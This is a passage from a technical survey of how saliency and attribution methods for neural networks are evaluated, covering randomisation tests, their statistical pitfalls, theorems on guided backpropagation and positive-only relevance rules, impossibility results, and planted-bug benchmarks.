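For maps scaled from 0 to 1, $C_2$ is usually 0.0009. If both variances are 0.04, the bound is 0.0009/0.0809, or about 0.011. With the same variances, if the patterns correlate at 0.5 and the averages are equal, SSIM is about 0.51. Because low similarity counts as evidence of sensitivity in this test, random dots would score better than a method whose maps legitimately keep some of their structure.

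Maps that are only partly noise also do better on the test. If each map is the sum of a meaningful pattern and an equally strong pattern of independent noise, the noise adds to the variances but not to the covariance, so the correlation between the maps is half what it would be without the noise. Binder and colleagues show that other measures have the same problem. Zero covariance also minimises Spearman's correlation, if negative values are again excluded, and maximises the mean squared difference between maps. When they scaled maps to a mean square of 1, the mean squared difference for plain gradients and integrated gradients came close to 2, which is what two unrelated maps centred on zero would give.

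This matters for the 2018 results because gradients in deep ReLU networks vary abruptly from one input to the next and look statistically like noise, which may be part of why the gradient map passed. A simple control, running a method twice on the same unchanged network, would expose a program that draws random dots but would not detect the gradient's noise-like behaviour, because its map would be identical both times.

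The word "noise" is debatable here. The gradient is the slope of the class score at one exact point, and if the network is jagged there, a speckled map describes it correctly. The speckle is noise only to someone who wants to know which regions of the picture mattered. Either way, the theorem shows that we can't tell a more faithful method from a noisier one by a lower similarity score alone.

### What the random layers leave in place

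The cascade randomises layers starting from the output, and Binder and colleagues argue that a faithful map should then change only partly. They write the network as $f(x,\theta_R)=g(\phi(x),\theta_R)$, where $\phi$ is the lower layers, which are still trained, and $g$ is the upper layers, which have random parameters $\theta_R$. If $\phi$ ignores a pixel, the output cannot depend on that pixel, whatever $g$ is. A faithful method must therefore give the pixel a score of zero both before and after randomisation, and these shared zeros make the two maps more similar.

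They illustrated this with VGG-16, keeping everything up to layer 12 and randomising the rest with five different seeds. They made the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that passes the class score back through the network, dividing each unit's share among its inputs according to how much they contributed. In photographs of a man with a fish and of a golf ball, the outline of the fish, the fingers, the flagstick and the ball stood out before and after randomisation, while the lake and the grass stayed unimportant. When the experimenters explained the activations at layer 12 directly, without the layers above, such uniform surfaces were already unimportant.

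A second theorem explains why the bright regions also tend to persist. Suppose that one group of inputs to a random unit is at least $K$ times stronger than another group, and that the strong group happens to push the unit up. With normally distributed random weights centred on zero, the probability that the weak group pushes it up at least as far is at most

$$\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(\frac{K}{\gamma}\right),\qquad \gamma=\sqrt{\frac{\text{number of weak inputs}}{\text{number of strong inputs}}}.$$

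For groups of equal size and $K=10$, this is about 3%. Strong features in the last trained layer therefore usually still dominate the output, even though the output is now meaningless. Adebayo and colleagues conjectured in 2018 that the maps depend mostly on the lower layers. Binder and colleagues agree, but they think a faithful method should show this.

Skip connections, which copy a layer's activations past the next few layers and add them back in, leave even more unchanged when a layer is randomised. Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer near the output of ResNet-34, a classifier built around such connections. The scores for the thousand classes still correlated with the old scores, and the LRP map stayed largely the same. When they split the map in two, the part that ran through the randomised path had changed a great deal but was weaker than the part that ran through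 the skip connection, which had hardly changed. A method could do better on this version of the test only by leaving out a contribution that the network uses.

Their other evidence is that two tests conflict. In an occlusion test, the experimenter covers the regions that a map marks as important and checks how quickly the model's confidence falls. Binder and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks, replacing the 30 highest-scoring regions one after another with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP did substantially better on this test than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, but the randomisation test ranked guided backpropagation below all three.

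Several of the paper's authors had introduced LRP in 2015, so this is another case of inventors defending their own method. They admit that the occlusion test is imperfect, because a partly blurred photograph is an unusual input and the results depend on how regions are covered. The conflict shows that at least one of the tests is a poor guide to quality, but not which one.

The theoretical argument is stronger, but it shows only that some similarity should remain after randomisation, not how much. We therefore can't use it to judge whether a map that barely changes has kept the right amount. Binder and colleagues also write that comparing a trained model with a mostly implausible one seems unrelated to any use of a well-trained model. This is hard to reconcile with the debugging example from 2018, in which a software error resets the top layers. A user who wants a map to reveal such an error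 needs a method that responds to those layers, even if the lower ones are intact.

One way around the problem is to randomise from the input upwards. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared the two orders on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Randomising a single layer reduced accuracy on ImageNet to chance, about one in a thousand, in both orders. But all the methods' maps changed more when randomisation started at the bottom. The maps from guided backpropagation and a form of LRP that follows only positive weights had seemed almost unaffected by randomisation from the top, but now changed clearly. The test's ranking of the methods changed only slightly.

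This fits *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which corrected its own result to say that guided backpropagation ignores the higher layers but not the lower ones. It also shows a weakness of the bottom-up order. Once the first layer is random, almost any method that uses the network's activations will produce a different map, so a method can pass without using the upper layers at all.

### Tasks that pull the maps apart

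A trained and an untrained network may also produce similar maps because there is only one thing in the picture to highlight. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, treat this as confounding, where a third factor influences both a supposed cause and its effect. The task determines both what the trained model learns and which images the experimenter uses for the comparison. On MNIST, a good map should highlight the digit. An untrained network that preserves the shape of its input may yield the same map, in which case the agreement is not evidence against the method.

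Their remedy is to include other tasks on which the same image could appear. Let $S(x;M)$ be the map for image $x$ and model $M$, let $M_t$ be the model trained on task $t$, and let $M'$ be an untrained one. The effect of training on the map is then

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t\big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)\Pr(T=t\mid X=x),$$

an average of the differences over the tasks, weighted by how likely each task is for that image. The 2018 experiments used only natural tasks, where the difference may be small for reasons unrelated to the method.

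Yona and Greenfeld therefore built artificial tasks where they knew what a correct map should look like. In one, they removed the bottom half from about 50% of the MNIST digits and trained a network to recognise the damaged ones. On intact digits, the guided backpropagation maps for this network looked clearly different from those for an untrained one. In another, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy, and guided backpropagation highlighted the added shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

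The third experiment used pairs of small photographs, for example an espresso next to a baboon. Only one picture in each pair determined the label. The experimenters fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 on the pairs to an accuracy of about 0.77. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso when applied to the fine-tuned network. It highlighted both pictures when applied to an untrained network or to the ImageNet network before fine-tuning. The plain gradient also passed these tests, so their results were no reason to prefer it to guided backpropagation.

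These results refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model, at least in its general form, but they don't show that the method responds to every part of the model. The experiments compared whole networks that differed in both their lower and upper layers, and the evidence consists of example maps judged by eye. A method could highlight the espresso and still fail to reveal that the last layer had been randomised.

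Results on text vary as well. Kokhlikyan and colleagues trained BERT to tell favourable from unfavourable film reviews and ran the cascade again. Integrated gradients, which had kept the outline of objects in photographs, now gave quite different word scores as soon as the first layer was random. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and they added up the scores for those numbers to get one score per word. Positive and negative scores cancelled out, so the totals could not preserve anything like an outline.

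Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are more sensitive to randomisation in text than in images, but their main comparison used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. When they applied Spearman's correlation to both in an appendix, the values were close to zero, with more spread for text. Part of the difference may therefore come from the choice of measure.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested four saliency methods on three detectors, which are networks that draw boxes around objects and name them. The methods were guided backpropagation, integrated gradients, and a SmoothGrad version of each. They inspected the maps for 15 images, looking for signs such as a change in texture or the outline of an edge detector, and scored each combination of method and detector. All four methods scored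 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, the two forms of integrated gradients scored 5 and the two forms of guided backpropagation scored 1.

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the method, and that EfficientDet-D0 is the most interpretable of the three detectors. The second conclusion is doubtful because EfficientDet-D0 contains no ReLUs. Guided backpropagation differs from the ordinary gradient only in how it treats ReLUs, so on this detector they were in effect testing the ordinary gradient. On Faster R-CNN, the guided backpropagation maps contained a checkerboard pattern after randomisation, and SSIM rated two checkerboards as similar even when the grid had moved across the image. They write that every method passed, but in their picture captions they write that Faster R-CNN failed. The same maps can support either reading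 because there is no agreed threshold for passing.

### Averaging out noise and measuring entropy

Hedström and colleagues offer two repairs, one for noise and one that avoids comparing maps altogether. In the smooth version of the test, they add random noise $\eta_i$ to the image $N$ times and average the maps before comparing them. If $\Phi(x,f)$ is the map for image $x$ and model $f$, $\hat f_l$ is the model after randomisation up to layer $l$, and $\rho$ is a similarity measure such as SSIM, the score is

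$$q_{\text{smooth}}=\rho\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Phi(x+\eta_i,f),\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Phi(x+\eta_i,\hat f_l)\right).$$

They recommend $N=50$, since the scores changed little as $N$ increased from there to 300. Averaging raised the similarity scores of gradient-based methods substantially but barely changed those of guided backpropagation, as expected if the noise objection is right. But the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Either noise accounts for a small part of the differences between methods, or this averaging removes only a small part of the noise.

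Averaging also changes what the test measures, because the gradient averaged over noisy copies of an image is SmoothGrad. The test therefore no longer clearly distinguishes the plain gradient from SmoothGrad. A user who gets a single noisy map in practice won't benefit from the smoothing used in the evaluation.

The other repair, the efficient version, needs only two maps per image, one from the trained model $f$ and one from the fully randomised model $\hat f$. It asks how much more complex the second is:

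$$q_{\text{efficient}}=\frac{\xi(\Phi(x,\hat f))-\xi(\Phi(x,f))}{\xi(\Phi(x,f))},\qquad \xi=-\sum_{i=1}^{B}p_i\log p_i.$$

$\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram of the map's scores. The experimenters sort the scores into $B=100$ bins, from lowest to highest, and $p_i$ is the share of pixels in bin $i$. The entropy is zero when all the scores are in one bin and largest when they are spread evenly across the bins. With only four bins, a map with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.94. If randomisation spreads the scores evenly, the entropy rises to 1.39 and the method's score is 0.47.

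Random dots have about the same entropy both times, so they score close to zero and no longer rank first automatically. They ranked low in most settings, although Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a form of LRP sometimes scored slightly lower. Guided backpropagation now ranked above the gradient-based methods, reversing the 2018 order. No method was best on every dataset and network.

However, a histogram does not record where the scores are. If a map's highlights moved from the dog to the grass while the scores kept the same distribution, the entropy would not change and the method would score zero. The efficient test also assumes that a faithful map of a random network should have a more even spread of scores. This is plausible, since such a network has not learned to concentrate on anything in particular, but it does not follow from the definition of faithfulness. On a mostly black image, for instance,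 gradient × input gives most pixels a score of zero whatever the parameters are.

Hedström and colleagues also tested the reliability of each version of the randomisation test. They made small changes to images and models, which should not affect a test's scores, and large changes, which should. They used the results to score each version's reliability from 0 to 1 on 16 combinations of dataset, network and set of methods. The original test never scored highest. The efficient version did in nine combinations and the smooth version in seven, often by less than the variation between runs. The highest score was 0.74.

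### Ranking methods and detecting dependence

These critics all accept that a map should depend on the model. Yona and Greenfeld say that their results do not refute the basic idea, and that nobody should use a method independent of the model to explain or debug it. Binder and colleagues agree that changing the parameters should change the model's behaviour and therefore its explanation. But they reject using the similarity score to decide which of two methods is better, and say it "should only be used as a binary test" of whether randomisation has any effect.

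The binary version of the test avoids most of the objections, but it excludes very little. The explanations from every method that Hedström and colleagues examined changed to some degree, so every method passed. An edge detector would still fail, but hardly anyone proposes using one as an explanation method. Yona and Greenfeld worried that a carefully run test might be too weak to distinguish between existing methods.

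A more useful middle course is to ask whether a map reveals one particular change, such as the scrambling of the last layer. Some methods' maps do and others' don't, which matters to a person looking for that fault, and answering the question doesn't require ranking the methods or judging their overall quality. Binder and colleagues suggest refinements in a similar spirit, such as comparing only the pixels that the intact layers respond to, or removing the part of the map that runs through a skip connection. These refinements would have to be worked out for each architecture, and Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the test would no longer be universal.

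### The test in 2025 and 2026

Use of the test is uneven. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a systematic review of explanation methods for models that combine inputs such as images and text, found no study in its sample that used a randomisation metric. It attributes this partly to the many choices involved, including what to randomise, how fast, and how to measure the change across different kinds of input.

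Some researchers have adopted the repairs. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of satellite images, uses the entropy version as one of ten metrics. The researchers favour this version for such images because it depends little on the properties of the data. Several of the other metrics assume a small object in a large scene, which is wrong when, for example, a forest fills the whole picture.

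Other papers cite the criticism but still judge the maps mainly by eye. Meijer and Bos (2025), in *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer*, present a method that shows which parts of an image bring it closer to another image or to a caption in a model's internal representation. They randomised VGG-16 from the top, from the bottom and one layer at a time, and relied more on how the maps looked than on the scores. The structure disappeared at once in both cascades, but when they randomised a single layer on its own, the rank correlation with the original map was as high as 0.92. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) supports its new method with a top-down cascade on one photograph of a sea lion. The animal's overall shape fades before the fine edges do, which the paper explains by the lower layers still being intact, much as Binder and colleagues would.

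Practice has improved in other respects. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten layers chosen at random instead of working from the top down. It adds a second check that shuffles the image's pixels instead of changing the model. *GeoXplain* (2026), which explains forecasts from the weather model Aurora, repeats the full randomisation with five random seeds on three forecasts. The total strength of the Aurora maps fell close to zero only once the randomisation had reached the layers that read the input. The paper says that passing the test is necessary but does not establish scientific validity.

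*Playing the network backward* compares the backward calculations that produce attribution maps, rather than the maps themselves. It describes several attribution methods, including LRP, as probability distributions over paths from the output back to the input, and measures the distance between the distributions for two networks. A distance of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they share no paths. On a vision transformer, an image network that divides the picture into patches, the distance rose during the cascade to about the level found between random networks. Yet the LRP maps before and after full randomisation had a rank correlation of magnitude 0.454. The backward calculation had changed almost completely, but much of that change disappeared when the method added up the paths to give one number per pixel.

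## Mathematical results on why a measure can ignore its target

An experiment can show that a method's maps hardly changed on the networks and images tested, while a proof can show that they could not have changed under stated assumptions. A proof can also identify the step in the method that is responsible and predict which untested methods will fail in the same way. Its main weakness is that trained networks usually meet the assumptions only in part. Binder and colleagues' bound on SSIM was a result of this kind about a similarity measure. The results below concern attribution methods first, then measures computed from a network's weights and activations.

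### Edges from an untrained filter

The simplest case is a network that slides a single 3×3 filter $w$ over a grey image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* derives its gradient exactly. The network is

$$l(x)=\sum_{i,j}\mathrm{ReLU}\big((w*x)_{ij}\big),\qquad (w*x)_{ij}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1}w_{km}\,x_{i-k,\,j-m}.$$

A pixel $x_{ij}$ affects only nine of the filter's outputs, those at positions $(i+k,j+m)$, and it affects each with weight $w_{km}$. Let $a$ be 1 where the filter's output is positive, so that the ReLU lets it through, and 0 elsewhere. By the chain rule, for any pixel away from the border,

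$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1}a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}.$$

The image affects the gradient only through the on-off pattern $a$ in the nine surrounding positions, so the gradient for one filter can take at most $2^9=512$ different values. Where the image is evenly lit, the filter gives the same output at all nine positions, so they are either all on or all off, and the gradient is either the sum of the weights or zero. Any other value requires a mixed pattern, which requires a change of brightness nearby.

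A one-dimensional version can be calculated by hand. The brightness jumps from 1 to 5 in the middle and is constant on either side, and each filter has three numbers $(w_{-1},w_0,w_1)$.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gradient with filter (−1, 1, 2) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient with filter (1, −1, −2) | 0 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
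| Gradient with filter (2, 1, −1) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The filters (−1, 1, 2) and (1, −1, −2) both mark the jump, although neither was trained. The filter (2, 1, −1) misses it because its output stays positive throughout. An arbitrary filter can therefore miss some edges, but it marks only places that are at an edge.

The gradient is correct, since it is the true slope of this network. The outline comes from the architecture and the picture. The derivation covers one layer, and the paper only suggests that something similar may hold for deeper networks.

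### Guided backpropagation as image recovery

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that guided backpropagation on a random network approximately returns the input image. Their network has one convolutional layer with $N$ filters, a ReLU, and an output layer that gives the class scores. The weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $c$.

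Take one small patch $y$ of the image. Filter $w_i$ responds to it with strength $w_i\cdot y$, and the output layer multiplies the response by a weight $v_i$. Guided backpropagation keeps a filter only if its response was positive on the way forward and the signal $v_i$ coming back is positive too. The patch's part of the map is therefore

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{ReLU}(v_i)\,w_i\,\mathbf 1[w_i\cdot y>0]\;\approx\;N\cdot\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\cdot\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}.$$

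The approximation replaces a sum over many filters with $N$ times the average term. The filters that survive the forward condition all have a positive component along the patch $y$. Their components perpendicular to $y$ cancel on average, so the average surviving filter looks like the patch. The factor $\mathrm{ReLU}(v_i)$ is never negative, so it can't reverse a filter's direction. The choice of class affects only the $v_i$, which have the same average for every class. Reassembling the patches therefore gives a picture of the input, whichever class the user asked about.

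The ordinary gradient has $v_i$ in place of $\mathrm{ReLU}(v_i)$. Since $v_i is negative as often as it is positive, the patches cancel, and Nie and colleagues proved that the result is close to pure noise. Discarding negative signals therefore makes guided backpropagation's pictures clean, but also makes them insensitive to the class.

The proof requires many filters relative to the size of a patch. For filters covering 3×3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand are enough for an error below 0.1. In a network without convolutions, the patch is the whole image, and the number needed becomes impractically large. In their test on a photograph of a tabby cat, a random convolutional network with 256 filters returned a recognisable cat, while a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units returned noise. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a shrunken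 photograph, the fully connected network did worse than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

The proof also assumes that all patches have about the same overall brightness $\lVert y\rVert$. In real photographs brightness varies, and because the formula divides by $\lVert y\rVert$, dim patches appear as strongly in the output as bright ones. The output is therefore closer to a contrast-enhanced copy than to the original.

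For trained networks, Nie and colleagues support their argument with experiments rather than a theorem. They argue that trained filters respond to particular patterns, such as edges, so patches without those patterns disappear and the image is only partly recovered. In a trained VGG-16, they found that the weights leading into different units of the first fully connected layer had nearly the same distribution. They concluded that backpropagating from each unit produces almost the same picture, so it hardly matters how the layers above combine these pictures. When they imperceptibly altered a photograph of a panda so that the network classified it as a "busby", a kind of fur hat, the gradient map changed a great deal but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed.

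If the trained lower layers determine which patches guided backpropagation keeps, its output can be unaffected by the upper layers, as in the 2018 tests, and still highlight the relevant picture, as in Yona and Greenfeld's tests.

### Positive-only rules and the loss of the upper layers

Many other attribution methods also change the backward calculation. A common one, the $z^+$ rule, gives each unit in a layer a relevance score and divides it among the units below in proportion to their positive contributions. Negative contributions get nothing. One form of LRP uses this rule, as do Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backpropagation. For a given image, each step down is a multiplication by a matrix with no negative entries, so the whole map is

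$$r_0=Z_1Z_2\cdots Z_n\,r_n,$$

where $r_n$ is the relevance at the top and $r_0$ the relevance of the pixels.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, proved that a long product of this kind approaches a matrix of rank one, which means that it has the form $c\,\gamma^{\top}$ for two fixed vectors. Multiplying it by any vector $v$ gives

$$c\,\gamma^{\top}v=(\gamma^{\top}v)\,c,$$

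which is always the same pattern $c$, scaled by a single number. Because users rescale saliency maps before viewing them, the scale disappears. The top layers can then at most flip the sign of the whole map.

Two-by-two matrices already show the effect. Suppose that every layer divides relevance according to

$$Z=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.4\\0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

If all the relevance starts on the first unit, (1, 0), the result after one layer is (0.7, 0.3), and if it all starts on the second, (0, 1), the result is (0.4, 0.6). These are easy to tell apart, but after two layers the results are (0.61, 0.39) and (0.52, 0.48), and after five they are (0.572, 0.428) and (0.570, 0.430). Each layer returns a weighted average of the columns of $Z$, so the range of possible results shrinks. If $Z$ has negative entries, a layer can also push results apart.

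The theorem assumes that the sequence of matrices has a limit, and that this limit has no zero column and no two orthogonal columns. Fully connected layers meet the condition on the columns. A convolution that covers only one position at a time does not, because it never mixes relevance between positions, so convergence happens separately at each position. Overlapping convolutions mix positions slowly, and a real network has a finite number of layers, so the theorem guarantees only a tendency to converge. How close a particular network comes to convergence has to be measured.

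Sixt and colleagues measured this convergence by starting two unrelated random relevance vectors at the top of a trained network and propagating them down through its layers. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, with 200 ImageNet photographs, the two vectors became almost parallel under nearly every modified backpropagation rule, with cosine similarities of at least 0.99. They converged less on VGG-16 under one LRP variant that gives heavy weight to negative contributions. Even in a six-layer network, the median cosine similarity for the $z^+$ rule was within a millionth of 1.

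The exceptions were the form of LRP equivalent to gradient × input, and DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations with those for a reference image. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When the experimenters removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged like the other methods, as the theory predicts.

In a fully trained VGG-16, the $z^+$ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical. This evidence is harder to dismiss than the randomisation test because the network stays intact, and Binder and colleagues' defence of maps that partly survive randomisation doesn't explain it. Sixt and colleagues allow that this may not matter in some uses, such as brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, where local detail may be all a doctor needs. They also confirmed a bug in the code behind the 2018 tests that had kept the guided backpropagation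 and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical when the early layers changed.

Guided backpropagation falls outside the rank-one theorem because it applies a ReLU to the signal and so is not a fixed chain of matrices. Nie and colleagues' proof does not cover LRP. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) address both methods in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They show that both kinds of rule remove terms that point away from the layer's input, and that in a random network with one hidden layer the result approximates the input. Their proof assumes only that the weights have no preferred direction, not that they follow a normal distribution. They conclude that such maps show which information from the input the network uses, and should not be read as importance scores. Their theorem applies only to random weights, so for trained networks this interpretation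 depends on their experiments.

### Questions that complete and linear methods cannot answer

Integrated gradients does not have the convergence problem, and its maps of signed values change when someone randomises the network. But a method can respond to the model and still be useless for a particular question about it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for every attribution method that is both complete and linear. These methods include integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players.

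Their version of completeness compares the output for $x$ with the average output over some baseline inputs $X$:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x)-\mathbb E\,f(X).$$

Some models are a sum of separate functions, one per feature. A method is linear, in their sense, if it gives each feature in such a model the score it would get if the model were that feature's function alone.

The questions concern what happens if someone changes one feature a little. Should a loan applicant try to raise a certain number or lower it? Does a watermark on an X-ray affect the diagnosis at all? Suppose that a user must decide between two such behaviours, A and B, by looking only at the attribution. Let $p$ be the user's lowest chance of being right over all the models that behave like A, and $q$ the lowest over those that behave like B. The theorem is that

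$$p+q\le 1.$$

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½, so the attribution guarantees nothing better.

The proof constructs models that behave differently near $x$ but get the same score. With one feature, completeness fixes the score at $f(x)-f(\hat x)$, where $\hat x$ is the baseline. Suppose the applicant has $x=5$ and the baseline is 0. One model rises from 3 at $x=0$ to 4 at $x=4$, 5 at $x=5$ and 6 at $x=6$. Another rises from 3 at $x=0$ to 6 at $x=4$, then falls to 5 at $x=5$ and 4 at $x=6$. The feature's score is 5 − 3 = 2 for both, but raising $x$ helps the applicant under the first model and hurts them under the second. Linearity extends the construction to many features, because a model may depend on just one of them.

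The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the baseline must include values outside the small range the user is asking about, as a black image usually does. Second, the set of possible models must include functions that bend like the ones above, which ReLU networks can represent exactly.

The guarantee does not apply to linear models, because they cannot curve. The plain gradient also gives the correct answer for small enough changes, because it doesn't depend on a distant baseline. Finally, the guarantee concerns the worst case, and training might rarely produce such models. To examine this, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for a family of simple curves with a random coefficient, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained neural networks on eight real datasets and found that SHAP and integrated gradients performed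 close to chance at identifying both the direction of change and whether a feature mattered.

On simple tables of data, the gradient and other local methods could do better. On images, no method did, but the experimenters treated each pixel as a feature. People seldom ask about single pixels, so this is weak evidence about what a map can show about a whole region. The experimenters suggest skipping the attribution and instead changing the feature and rerunning the model many times to see what happens.

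*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. If height in centimetres and height in inches both predict an outcome, one good model may rely on centimetres and an equally good one on inches. A ranking that is faithful to each model then changes between them, while a ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of them. The only way to avoid this conflict is to leave the two features unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete. The proof is four lines long, and the authors checked it by computer in the formal language Lean.

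### Measures that change when the function does not

In the loan example, two models can also behave identically near the applicant but get different scores. A third model that matched the first from $x=4$ upwards but started at $f(0)=7$ would score −2, whereas the first scores 2.

Networks offer an easy way to produce this failure, because different parameters can compute exactly the same function. For any positive number $b$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(bz)=b\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. It follows that

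$$2\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(3x)=1\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(6x)$$

for every $x$. Both sides are 6 at $x=1$ and 0 at $x=-1$. But the sum of squared weights, a common measure of a network's size or complexity, is $2^2+3^2=13$ on the left and $1^2+6^2=37$ on the right. With weights $3b$ and $2/b$, the sum is $9b^2+4/b^2$, which can take any value from 12 upwards. A change of parameters that leaves the function alone is a function-preserving reparameterisation. The gradient with respect to $x$ is unaffected by it, since it depends only on the function. Wang and colleagues list this property, under the name "implementation invariance", among the conditions that designers set for attribution methods.

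Two papers from 2026 apply this idea to measures that researchers use in practice. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) examines metrics that are supposed to show, from a network's weights alone, how well it is trained. Rescaling rules out several of them because it can make their values arbitrarily large or small. It does not change the best-known metric, $\alpha$, which describes how quickly the eigenvalues of a layer's weight matrix (multiplied by its own transpose) tail off, because it preserves the ratios between those eigenvalues. Proponents of $\alpha$ regard values between 2 and 6 as a sign of good training.

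To test $\alpha$, the researchers trained 100 small networks on MNIST and then reset one layer at a time to the values it had before training. For three of the middle layers, this reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points but often sent $\alpha$ far outside the range of 2 to 6. Replacing layers with fresh random numbers reduced accuracy to about chance, yet $\alpha$ often stayed near 5. The researchers also randomised single layers in two image classifiers and two versions of the language model GPT-2, and found correlations between $\alpha$ and performance no stronger than −0.134.

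The resets preserve the function only roughly. Resetting one of those middle layers left about 96% of the networks' predictions unchanged, so a defender of $\alpha$ could argue that it reflected a small real difference. That argument can't explain the cases in which $\alpha$ looked healthy in a ruined network.

Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, avoids the difficulty by using changes that preserve a model's outputs exactly, apart from rounding. A language model's activations for a word define a point in a space with many axes. Rotating the axes and adjusting the neighbouring weights to match does not change the model's outputs.

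Karasan applied such rotations to parallel analysis, a method that estimates how many independent patterns, or components, a set of activations contains. It shuffles each coordinate separately to break the links between them, then counts the components that are stronger in the real data than in the shuffled data. The fault lies in using the shuffled data as the null model, because rotating the real data can change the shuffled data's variances even though the real data keep the same shape. Suppose that all the variation, with a variance of 8, runs in one direction. If that direction coincides with an axis, shuffling changes nothing important, so the strongest component in the shuffled data also has a variance of 8 and the count is zero. If the direction lies halfway between two axes, each axis has a variance of 4. Shuffling breaks the link between them, so the strongest component in the shuffled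 data has a variance of only about 4 and the count is one.

The effect was large in five language models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. Karasan used each model to judge whether a passage contained the evidence needed to answer a question, and compared the results before and after rotation in 75 combinations of model, dataset and rotation. In the median combination, the component count changed for 79% of passages and the final decision for 26%. Repeating the analysis with new random shuffles but no rotation changed none of 1,200 decisions. When Karasan only centred the data, rotation left the strengths of the real components exactly the same, but 1,141 of 1,200 counts still changed.

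The typical change was only two components out of about 39, so the number is still useful as a rough estimate. The decisions were affected more because they depend on a fixed cut-off. Two alternative scores, which depend on the angles and distances between activations and not on the axes, changed by less than one part in ten million. They separated passages with and without evidence about as well as the original score.

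Karasan also proved that no better shuffle can fix this for models that allow every rotation. A reference built only from the data cannot simultaneously keep each coordinate's distribution, remove the correlations between coordinates, and rotate along with the data.

### Two conditions

Let $\theta$ and $\theta'$ be two versions of a model, $T$ the target and $M$ the measure. Avoiding both of the thermometer's faults means meeting two conditions:

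$$T(\theta)\ne T(\theta')\;\Rightarrow\;M(\theta)\ne M(\theta'),$$
$$T(\theta)=T(\theta')\;\Rightarrow\;M(\theta)=M(\theta').$$

Either condition is trivial to meet alone. A printout of all the parameters changes whenever the model does, and a program that always prints 7 never changes when it shouldn't. Meeting both is an ideal that real measures reach only to a degree, as with Larroulet Philippi's "all" and "only".

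The target determines which changes count as violations. The sum of squared weights is a poor measure of what a network computes but a good measure of how large its weights are. Some compression methods rotate a model's axes because the same function can be easier to store in one set of coordinates than in another. A researcher therefore has to name the target before choosing the test. If the target is the function, randomising the parameters checks the first condition, and rescaling or rotating them checks the second.

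## Attribution methods tested against planted answers and human users

Randomisation tests lack a positive control, which for a saliency map would be a case where the correct explanation is known in advance. Human judgement can't supply one, because people looking at an image don't know which parts of it the network used. *AttributionLab* (2023) warns that the network may have used something other than the dog in a photograph even if the map highlights the dog, and may have used the dog even if the map highlights the grass.

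Researchers test attribution methods against planted answers by building a dataset or model in which a chosen feature has to matter, then checking whether the method finds it. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) used pictures of objects pasted onto scenes, which a network could learn to sort by object or by scene. Some methods were more likely than others to credit features that mattered less. Researchers have since used planted answers to test metrics of faithful reasoning and sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into simpler parts.

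### A background that gives the answer away

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and colleagues planted bugs in the training data, in the model's parameters and in the images given to the trained model. For the parameter bug, they used cascading randomization, replacing VGG-16's weights with random values layer by layer. Guided backpropagation and similar methods failed this test.

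For the main data bug, they pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, and trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. The network got 97% right on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals, so it had learned to use the background. They reasoned that a correct attribution map should give all the importance to the background.

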